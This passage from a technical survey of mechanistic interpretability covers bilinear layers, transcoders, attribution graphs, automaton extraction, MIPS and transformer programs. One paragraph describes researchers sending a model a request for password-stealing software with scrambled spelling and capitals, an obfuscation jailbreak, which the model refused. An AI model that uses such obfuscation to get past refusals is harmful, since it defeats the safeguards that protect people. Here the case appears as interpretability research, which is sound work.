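x1·x2 = 0.5 · ((x1 + x2)/√2)² − 0.5 · ((x1 − x2)/√2)²

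At (3, 1) this is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, which matches 3 × 1. The product has become a sum of two terms, and the equation holds for every input, not just those near a particular one. But the terms belong to the directions x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the effect of x1 still depends on x2, and vice versa. Squaring also discards signs, so (−3, −1) gives 3 as well.

The same steps work for any weighted combination of outputs, such as the one that raises a particular logit. The analyst adds up the matrices B with those weights and finds the eigenvectors of the sum. The result is readable only if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports this low-rank structure in layers trained on various tasks, and finds interpretable parts in the weights without running the network on any data. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports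 that weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) and noise during training made the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

Bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers in language models and slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models. The bigger obstacle to using them is that developers have to build them into a model from the start. The algebra also applies to only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in a row compute fourth powers and products of four inputs, which no single matrix can describe.

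### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP in a model that someone has already trained. It takes the MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output using a large set of features, of which only a few are active on any token:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

TC(h) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is an encoder vector, which determines when a feature is active. Each column of W_dec is a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A sparse autoencoder has the same two parts but reproduces its own input, while a transcoder reproduces what the layer does to its input. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

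loss = ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

over many tokens. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, leave out the penalty and keep only the 48 largest activations for each token.

The transcoder is still nonlinear. With its two matrices and a ReLU between them, it resembles an MLP that is much wider and mostly inactive. What becomes linear is the connection between features in different layers. An earlier feature adds its decoder vector to the stream, and a later one multiplies the stream by its encoder vector, so the direct connection between them has a fixed weight:

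w = (decoder vector of the earlier feature) · (encoder vector of the later one)

In the per-layer version, every MLP gets its own transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over layers:

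ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · z(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

They chose this design because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features of the first layer. This account is shorter but may be less accurate. The per-layer features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another over several layers, and if the model works this way, the cross-layer account omits that interaction.

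The cross-layer version needs many more decoder weights, because each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer version for a Llama model with a billion weights in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Without compression, the stored activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of 11.5%. For Haiku they used 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLPs of the research model at once, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. This figure is lower because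 they had excluded easy prompts. Errors also accumulate, because each substitute receives input that earlier substitutes have distorted.

In principle, the fixed weights between a transcoder's features describe the model's behaviour on all inputs. But because millions of features share one stream, almost every pair has some weight between them, and many of even the largest weights connect features that were never active together in a sample of 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of it, but also ranks some connections highly even though their actual weights are tiny. The weights made sense for features involved in two-digit addition, but were mostly hard to understand elsewhere. Researchers therefore usually study a transcoder on one input at a time, by drawing an attribution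 graph.

### Building an attribution graph

Researchers run the original model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each position. They then compute what each transcoder gets wrong, as an error term:

e = MLP(h) − TC(h)

Ameisen and colleagues add e back as a constant and hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the run. The result, which they call the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and output on the prompt. As with Golden's detached Jacobian, the match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence about the model's mechanism.

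The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a node s to a later node t gives the direct effect of s on t. If s is a feature, this is

A(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) now adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads that don't pass through another MLP. Suppose that three nodes feed a feature. One is a feature at the same position with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, which contributes 2. Another is a feature at an earlier word with an activation of 6. A head copies its output with an attention weight of 0.25, and the copied vector has a product of 2 with the encoder vector, so the contribution is 6 × 0.25 × 2 = 3. An error term contributes −1. The feature's input, before its own activation function, is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

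Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. A feature may matter mostly through others, which means that its direct edges understate its importance. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1, and collect the results in a matrix A. The total influence along chains of every length is then

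B = A + A² + A³ + …

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They measure influence in absolute values, so a feature that works against the output counts as much as one that supports it. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in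 2, so the pathways are less separate than the first result suggests.

Some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed because, with attention held constant, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. Predictions about effects further along the chain are more informative. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the changes in later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

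### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before the job title. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used prompts like this to look for planning inside five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a suitable context before it; being able to read the later word from the activations isn't enough.

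All five models gave "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-weight model did as well with "an", and the two smallest always answered "a". In the largest model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" activated features that promote the article "an".

To test this over the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active at the last word of the prompt, and either raise the score of the planned word or have that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most. In sentences that needed "an", setting these features to zero made it less likely. Where a model had wrongly answered "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help. The interventions hardly affected sentences that needed "a", probably because a model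 can give the more common article without working out the noun.

The "accountant" features might have raised the score of "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features and froze all the others. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. This supports the route in the graph, where the planning features act through features for the article. However, the planning features carried only a small share of the total influence, and the evidence concerns planning only one word ahead. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, they often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

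Graphs may also be useful for statistical analysis, without anyone reading them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of a Llama model with transcoders and drew a graph for each step of its written reasoning. They summarised each graph in statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, and trained a classifier on these to recognise faulty steps. In arithmetic, the classifier ranked a faulty step above a sound one 92% of the time, against 76% for the best method that used only outputs or activations. On school word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. However, to catch 95% of the faulty arithmetic steps, the classifier would also flag 37% of the sound ones. The statistics carry information about errors, but they could do so even if many of the graphs' edges were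 wrong.

### What the graph leaves out

Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect of error terms with two scores. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is harder to keep high because losses compound at each step. If every node received 20% of its input from error terms, completeness would be 0.8, but only 0.8³, or about half, of the influence along three-step chains would trace back to the prompt.

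For one prompt, with 10 million features each, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer graph has shorter chains, so errors can enter at fewer points. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and the small Llama model, but these figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ.

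Pruning removes more. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

A method with a good average score can still fail completely on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, and people who want to explain how a model responds to an attack will often be working with such prompts.

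They argue in defence that the error terms at least make the gap visible, and that a partial graph can still contain a mechanism that interventions confirm. This is fair for the cases they confirmed, but it doesn't help with features that matter because they are inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names switch off features for "can't answer", and a graph of active features omits the latter. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

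A graph also explains only the output it starts from, usually the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) instead started from a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the activations. In a small Gemma model, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph always changed the token and barely affected the score. A next-token graph would therefore have missed much of how the model represented toxicity. The two sets of features were less distinct in their effects for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases.

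### Explaining attention as well

Holding attention constant can remove the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not that a head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for option B, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this problem made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

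Their reply is that the problem divides in two. The graph explains what moves between positions, given the attention weights, and a separate analysis can explain the weights. Before softmax, and apart from a scaling constant, the score that a head gives to position j from position i is

score(i, j) = xᵢ M xⱼᵀ

where M is a learned matrix. Like the bilinear layer, this is a sum over pairs. If each stream is a sum of features, every feature at i combines with every feature at j to raise or lower the score. A hundred active features at each position already make 10,000 pairs, for one head and one pair of words.

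*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such pairs of features and adds the pairs to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) aims for a more compact account. It splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. The attention score between two positions is high when their features line up in one of these parts.

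*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) avoids the large number of pairs by tracing whole heads and MLPs instead of features, so it also needs no training. The method starts with the score of the output token and passes credit for it backwards. At each head, it divides the credit equally among the query (the stream at i), the key (the stream at j) and the value (what the head copies). The attention score is linear in the key when the query is fixed, and linear in the query when the key is fixed, so each share splits into one term per earlier component.

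Chen and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Earlier experiments had shown that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. When they traced the queries of the copying heads 300 times, the suppressing heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1. When they traced the keys instead, the suppressing heads appeared in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. The method therefore recovered both the connection between the heads and the fact that it works through the queries.

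But a component can receive a lot of credit without being causally important. First-layer components received high credit on every prompt, even on control prompts that removed the task. Components with a known role in the task appeared far less often on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should make this kind of comparison before treating credit as importance.

Another option is to train a substitute for attention too. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, describes "multitoken transcoders", in which each feature has its own mixture of the existing heads' attention patterns. This could help where several heads perform one function together, but it doesn't explain how those patterns arise, because they still come from the original model. None of these methods is standard yet. Draye and colleagues' software still holds attention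 constant, and they list attention as a next step.

### Matching outputs with a different function

A transcoder could match the MLP exactly on its training text and still compute a different function. Similarly, if a substitute for the distance network were trained only on inputs with x1 greater than x2, it could learn x1 − x2, which is wrong wherever x2 is greater. This is part of Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to substitutes with a different functional form. The objection doesn't apply to a bilinear layer, because its matrices describe the layer that the model actually uses.

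Ameisen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a substitute that produces the right answer in a different way from the original model. They try to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by matching the output of every MLP instead of just the model's final output. They also made the same small changes to the activations in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect this is partly because they held the normalisation denominators constant.

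These results look worse than those of the individual case studies, most of which succeeded. The tests in the case studies were easier to pass, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, chose the layers where the change had the most effect, and checked only whether later features and outputs moved in the right direction. Larger transcoders, which reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately, did slightly worse on the stricter comparison.

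## Discretising activations and extracting rules

Transcoders and bilinear layers simplify the connections between parts of a network, but the activations remain continuous. Discretising the activations into a finite set of codes lets a researcher write down a rule for each code. If the rules are short enough, they read like a computer program. This has worked best for small networks and for tasks that are already discrete, such as adding binary numbers or checking that brackets match.

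### The distance network in codes

The simplest code for a neuron records only whether it is on. The distance network then has three codes: "first neuron on", "second neuron on" and "neither on", which occurs when the two inputs are equal. The inputs (3, 1) and (9, 1) share the code "first neuron on", but the network outputs 2 for the first and 8 for the second. If each code can have only one output, the best choice for these two inputs is the mean of 2 and 8, which is 5 and is off by 3 in both cases.

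Using more codes reduces the error. Suppose the first neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10. If we divide this range into m equal intervals and replace each activation with the midpoint of its interval, the largest possible error is 5/m. With two intervals, the activations for our two inputs become 2.5 and 7.5. Each is off by 0.5, but other activations can be off by up to 2.5. To keep every error below 0.1, we would need more than 50 intervals.

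The alternative is to keep the three codes and give each one a linear rule:

| Code | Rule for the output |
|---|---|
| First neuron on | x1 − x2 |
| Second neuron on | x2 − x1 |
| Neither on | 0 |

This is exact for every input. The codes identify the network's linear regions, and the rules are the linear forms that OpenBox would compute for them. Codes work well here for deciding which formula applies, but poorly for recording how large a number is.

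### Thresholds and clusters

Cutting every activation into intervals soon becomes impractical. With q intervals for each of d activations, there are qᵈ possible codes, so even two intervals for each of 50 activations give 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Most of these never occur, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

K-means clustering places the codes close to the data. The algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each activation vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. For a single neuron with activations of 2, 3, 8 and 9 and k = 2, the centres settle at 2.5 and 8.5. Researchers have applied clustering to the hidden states of recurrent networks and to the keys and queries that attention heads compare.

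The researcher still has to choose k. A more basic problem is that k-means groups activations by distance, and nearby activations can lead to different outputs. No choice of k guarantees that k-means will separate them.

### Learned codebooks

Another approach is to put the codes inside the network and train it to work with them. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, did this with transformers that others had already trained. They inserted a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, at each attention head or after each MLP, just before the result joins the residual stream. The codebook compares the activation a with every code cᵢ by cosine similarity:

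sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

It then picks the k most similar codes and passes on their sum in place of a. The codes are not weighted, so each is either present or absent. Naming one code out of 10,000 takes 14 bits and naming a set of eight takes 91 bits, while a list of 1,024 activations at 16-bit precision takes 16,384 bits.

Picking the top k is a problem for training, because a small change in the activation usually leaves the choice the same and so gives no gradient. Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which ignores the choice when it computes gradients. The chosen codes receive gradients and the others receive none, while the layers before the codebook are updated as if their activation had passed through unchanged. The training loss is

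loss = next-token loss + mean squared difference between a and the sum of the chosen codes

Cosine similarity ignores length, so without the second term the codes could keep growing. That term adjusts only the codes, not the activation.

The largest model had 410 million weights and 24 layers. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles with different codebooks:

| Codebooks in the 410-million model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
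|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Every attention head, 64 codes at a time | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Every attention head, 8 codes at a time | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Every MLP, 100 codes at a time | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Every MLP in 16 slices, 64 codes for each slice | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight codes per head, the model predicts text about as well as a model from the same family with 160 million weights and no codebooks, which had a loss of 2.72. The codebooks also slow the model down by at least half. Codebooks worsened predictions less in a one-layer model trained on children's stories, where eight codes per head raised the loss from 1.57 to 1.66 and 100 codes after the MLP did not raise it.

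Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes match real states on a task whose states they knew. They built a machine with 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors, and trained a four-layer transformer on its sequences. The original transformer made valid transitions 96.8% of the time. This fell to 63.7% when every head and MLP used one code at a time, but was 91.5% with 16 codes and 95.8% with 128.

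In the one-code model, many MLP codes each responded to one particular state. They detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state, so the codes affect the output. But this model makes invalid transitions more than a third of the time. The versions that came closest to the original describe each activation as a sum of many codes, which is much harder to interpret.

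The language models also had readable codes, such as those for months of the year or for fighting. When Tamkin and colleagues switched on the codes for football throughout a text, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. They had picked these codes by hand, so we can't infer from this result what a typical code does.

### One-hot attention

Attention produces continuous values even when everything it copies is discrete. A head that copies the values 1 and 5 with weights 0.75 and 0.25 outputs 2, which is neither value. One-hot attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, so the output is always one of the copied values.

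Like the choice of codes, a one-hot choice gives no gradient. Researchers therefore usually start training with soft attention and sharpen it gradually by lowering a "temperature" τ:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

For two positions with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.58 and 0.42 at τ = 3, 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and more than 0.9999 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. Gumbel-softmax, a common version, also adds random noise to the scores to vary the choices during training.

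One-hot attention can't average or count. A soft head that attends equally to every position can compute how often each letter occurs in a string, but a one-hot head can only copy the letter at one position. Designs that use one-hot attention therefore often add a separate component for counting.

### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Most early work on turning codes into rules concerned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol xₜ, the network computes a new hidden state from the previous one:

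hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A finite automaton works in the same way but has a fixed list of states and a table of transitions. To check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, an automaton needs two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing. If we replace a network's hidden states with codes, the table of transitions between codes is an automaton.

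In 1996, Omlin and Giles discretised hidden states by dividing the range of each hidden value into equal intervals, which split the state space into cells. For each cell they reached, they took one example hidden state, ran the network from it on every symbol, and recorded which cell came next. If a cell contained hidden states that behaved differently, the example did not represent them all, and the method could not detect this.

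*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) splits cells only when there is a reason to. It uses L* (Angluin, 1987), an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given strings should be accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher has to supply a string on which it fails.

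The network can answer the first kind of question directly. For the second, Weiss and colleagues build another automaton from the hidden states and compare the two:

1. They put all hidden states into one cell, which gives a very crude automaton.
2. They explore this automaton alongside the one that L* proposes until they find a conflict.
3. They run the network on the strings involved. If the proposal from L* is wrong, they return a failing string to L*.
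4. If the cells are at fault, they split the one that merged two different kinds of hidden state and start the comparison again.

The first split cuts along several dimensions to keep the method from stopping too early with a tiny automaton. Each later split adds one cell. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both could be wrong about an untested string.

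The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven languages in a standard benchmark, taking under two seconds for each. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on random languages and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the method finished with exactly the language the network had been trained on.

They also tried balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can check to unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for each level of nesting. With each counterexample, L* extended its automaton by one level. The final automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that were almost right to a depth of three. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

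L* uses only the network's answers, so the automaton it returns describes the network's behaviour. The automaton's states don't necessarily correspond to separate groups of hidden states.

### MIPS and the search for a formula

A transition table can be correct but too long to understand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) look for a formula that generates the table. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), first searches for the smallest recurrent network that can do a task with perfect test accuracy.

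Even a minimal network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights give the same outputs. For example, we can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights applied to it to cancel the change. MIPS uses this freedom to remove as many connections between hidden values as it can, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

Next it maps the hidden states to integers or bits. Suppose a single hidden value takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so we can write

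h = 1.5 · n + 0.2, with n = 1, 2, 4, 5

and replace h with the integer n. With several hidden values, MIPS looks for a grid in the same way. If the states form 2ᵇ clusters instead, it treats them as b bits and tries every way of assigning bits to clusters, keeping the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

The last step is symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits the resulting table. For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which stood for two bits. With c and d as the next pair of digits, MIPS found the rules

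output digit = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

The program adds binary numbers by the method people learn at school, using XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for proving that programs are correct, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers, which testing the network could not have shown.

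The simplification step makes the programs MIPS produces much easier to understand. For a task that adds the last five numbers, the simplified program stores each number, shifts the stored numbers along by one place and adds them up. Without the simplification step, MIPS produced a program for the same task full of constants such as 198 and 483, which make it hard to see that the program is adding anything.

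MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 30 failures happened during extraction. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling an earlier number | 1 to 5 steps back | None |
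| Adding recent numbers | Last 2 to 7, or all so far | None |
| Parity of bits | Last 2, last 3, all so far | Last 4 |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Smallest, largest or most frequent number | None | All 5 |
| Dividing a binary number | None | By 3, 5 and 7 |
| Balanced brackets and palindromes | None | Both |

The method often stops working abruptly as the number of possible values grows. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states are close to a grid, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong entries in the table. A person could ignore those entries, but the search fails because no simple formula fits the whole table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network tracks a continuous quantity, so there is no finite table to recover.

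### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the extraction problem by restricting the network before training. Their models follow RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The residual stream holds a set of named variables, such as the token and its position, and each component writes its result to a new variable instead of adding it to the existing ones. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table maps each query value to the key value to look for, and the head copies from the nearest matching position. Another kind of head counts matches. The MLPs read two variables each and work as lookup tables.

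Friedman and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to learn which variables each head reads and what goes into the tables, lowering the temperature during training. At the end, they keep the most likely option for each choice and convert the resulting model into a Python program that gives the same outputs.

The model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.1 on a standard task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, while a standard transformer scored 70.5. Most of the other tasks were small puzzles on sequences of 8 or 16 symbols. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such models on these puzzles and on two addition tasks. They counted both how often the whole answer was right and how many of its tokens were right.

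| Task | 2023 accuracy | 2026 tokens right | 2026 whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol (histogram) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count symbols with equal counts | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
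| Add two numbers | not tested | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Add with position hints | not tested | 91.52% | 39.66% |

These are the best of 240 models for each task. On the addition task, a model that gets three quarters of the tokens right hardly ever gets the whole sum right. Friedman and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on longer sequences and larger vocabularies. In the hardest setting, their models' accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below that of standard transformers. They mainly blame the training, because they could write correct programs by hand for many tasks that the models failed to learn.

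Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost in the move to discrete choices. At one point in a training run on addition, the soft model got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program they converted it to at that point got the digits of only 14.2% of answers right. Sharpening the choices gradually during training worked better, but accuracy still ended at 56.1%. In another task, five models all passed 99.89% while soft, but only one was still perfect at the end. The soft models apparently relied on mixtures that no single choice could replace.

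The code does make some errors easy to explain. One histogram program made no errors on its test sample, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it output six each time. Its code counted to seven correctly but had no label for "seven", because no training example had required one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Checks like this are possible only for short inputs. For the task of counting symbols with equal counts, a logic solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

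*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of restricted transformer with the formula search from MIPS. Each variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, and small two-input MLPs do the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues work out what each head does by testing whether it copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. They then use symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP. They report results comparable to MIPS on the discrete tasks both methods attempted, and their method also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values, where MIPS fails.

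### Programs from ordinary transformers

All of these transformers had special designs. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) mentions work from 2024 that treated ordinary transformers as black boxes and approximated them with finite automata. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead start from the weights of small models similar to GPT-2.

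They first replace each normalisation layer with a linear one, as Baroni and colleagues did for GPT-2. They prove that any such transformer can then be rewritten exactly as a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so they remove every part that has little effect on the output. Where they can, they replace the remaining matrices with simple standard ones, such as "attend where the key equals the query". They count a program as a success if it matches the model's predictions at every position that matters on at least 90% of inputs.

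For finding the most frequent character in a string, the exact program for a one-layer model had 56 lines, and the one for a four-layer model had more than 16 million. Both shrank to the same three lines, which compute each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. For copying a string without repeated characters, the method recovered an induction head, a known mechanism that finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs the token after it.

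These programs keep soft attention and real-valued variables, so they are less discrete than Transformer Programs. But a table of shares naturally describes what the model does here, and converting it to codes would only add error.

The method found programs only for models that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Models for eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks passed this test, and the method found programs for all eight. Models for 14 of the 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) also passed, and the method found programs for nine of those. Huang and colleagues take the failures as a sign that those models contain no short program. That may be right, but the method can also fail for technical reasons. For example, one model for nested brackets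 stopped working when they linearised its normalisation layers.

The models had one to four layers and a residual stream of at most 256 numbers. If their MLPs have the usual proportions, they have at most about three million weights, not counting embeddings. GPT-2 Small has 124 million. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program. They suggest that one might contain short programs for particular tasks, but have not tested this.

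### Signs that the codes are failing

If codes correspond to real states, their number should level off as the researcher adds data or demands more accuracy. In the distance network it never levels off, because halving the error doubles the number of intervals. Weiss and colleagues saw something similar when they applied the equal-interval method to their networks. After 1,000 seconds it had often produced more than 60,000 states and still had no complete automaton. The partial automata were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that the method had given nearly every hidden state its own cell, like a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation.

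A growing automaton can also point to a fault in the network. One of their networks recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on training and test data, but extraction soon showed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The automaton grew to 134 states, with accuracy on the training set close to chance, before the extraction ran out of time on the next step. The network had apparently learned something much more complicated than the rule for email addresses.

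A second warning sign is that the output changes while the code stays the same. At (3, 1) the distance network's hidden activations are (2, 0), and at (9, 1) they are (8, 0). These vectors point in the same direction, so a codebook that uses cosine similarity gives them the same codes, however many codes it has. Only retraining the earlier layers could fix this, by making the direction depend on the distance. This may be partly why codebooks need fine-tuning. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the 410-million-parameter model and trained only the codebooks, it reached 31% accuracy, compared with 46% when they trained everything. A simple check is to scale an activation without changing its code and see whether the original network's output changes.

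The rules can also be correct but too long to read. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found that it was a collection of rules of thumb. For positions near the start of the sequence, one attention head attends to a 1 and makes 1 a more likely output. For later positions, it does the same with 4. They suggest reading such a program as many small functions, each understandable by itself, and using ordinary debugging tools to follow how the functions combine.

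Lee and colleagues tried this on programs for ranking symbols by frequency, which had more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components each. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the first program output 4, 4, 1. It counted the four 4s correctly, but in the second position that count lowered the score for "3" by 8.6 and the score for "4" by only 1.4, so "4" scored highest. A larger model, retrained with more examples of ties, output 4, 1, 1 for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues could explain both mistakes line by line but could not work out the full algorithm of either program.

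## Separating the effects of different inputs

Programs like these are hard to understand mainly because their lines interact, and separating is the heuristic for dealing with those interactions. It is easiest to start with the inputs, because separating their effects requires only the network's outputs, not its activations or weights.

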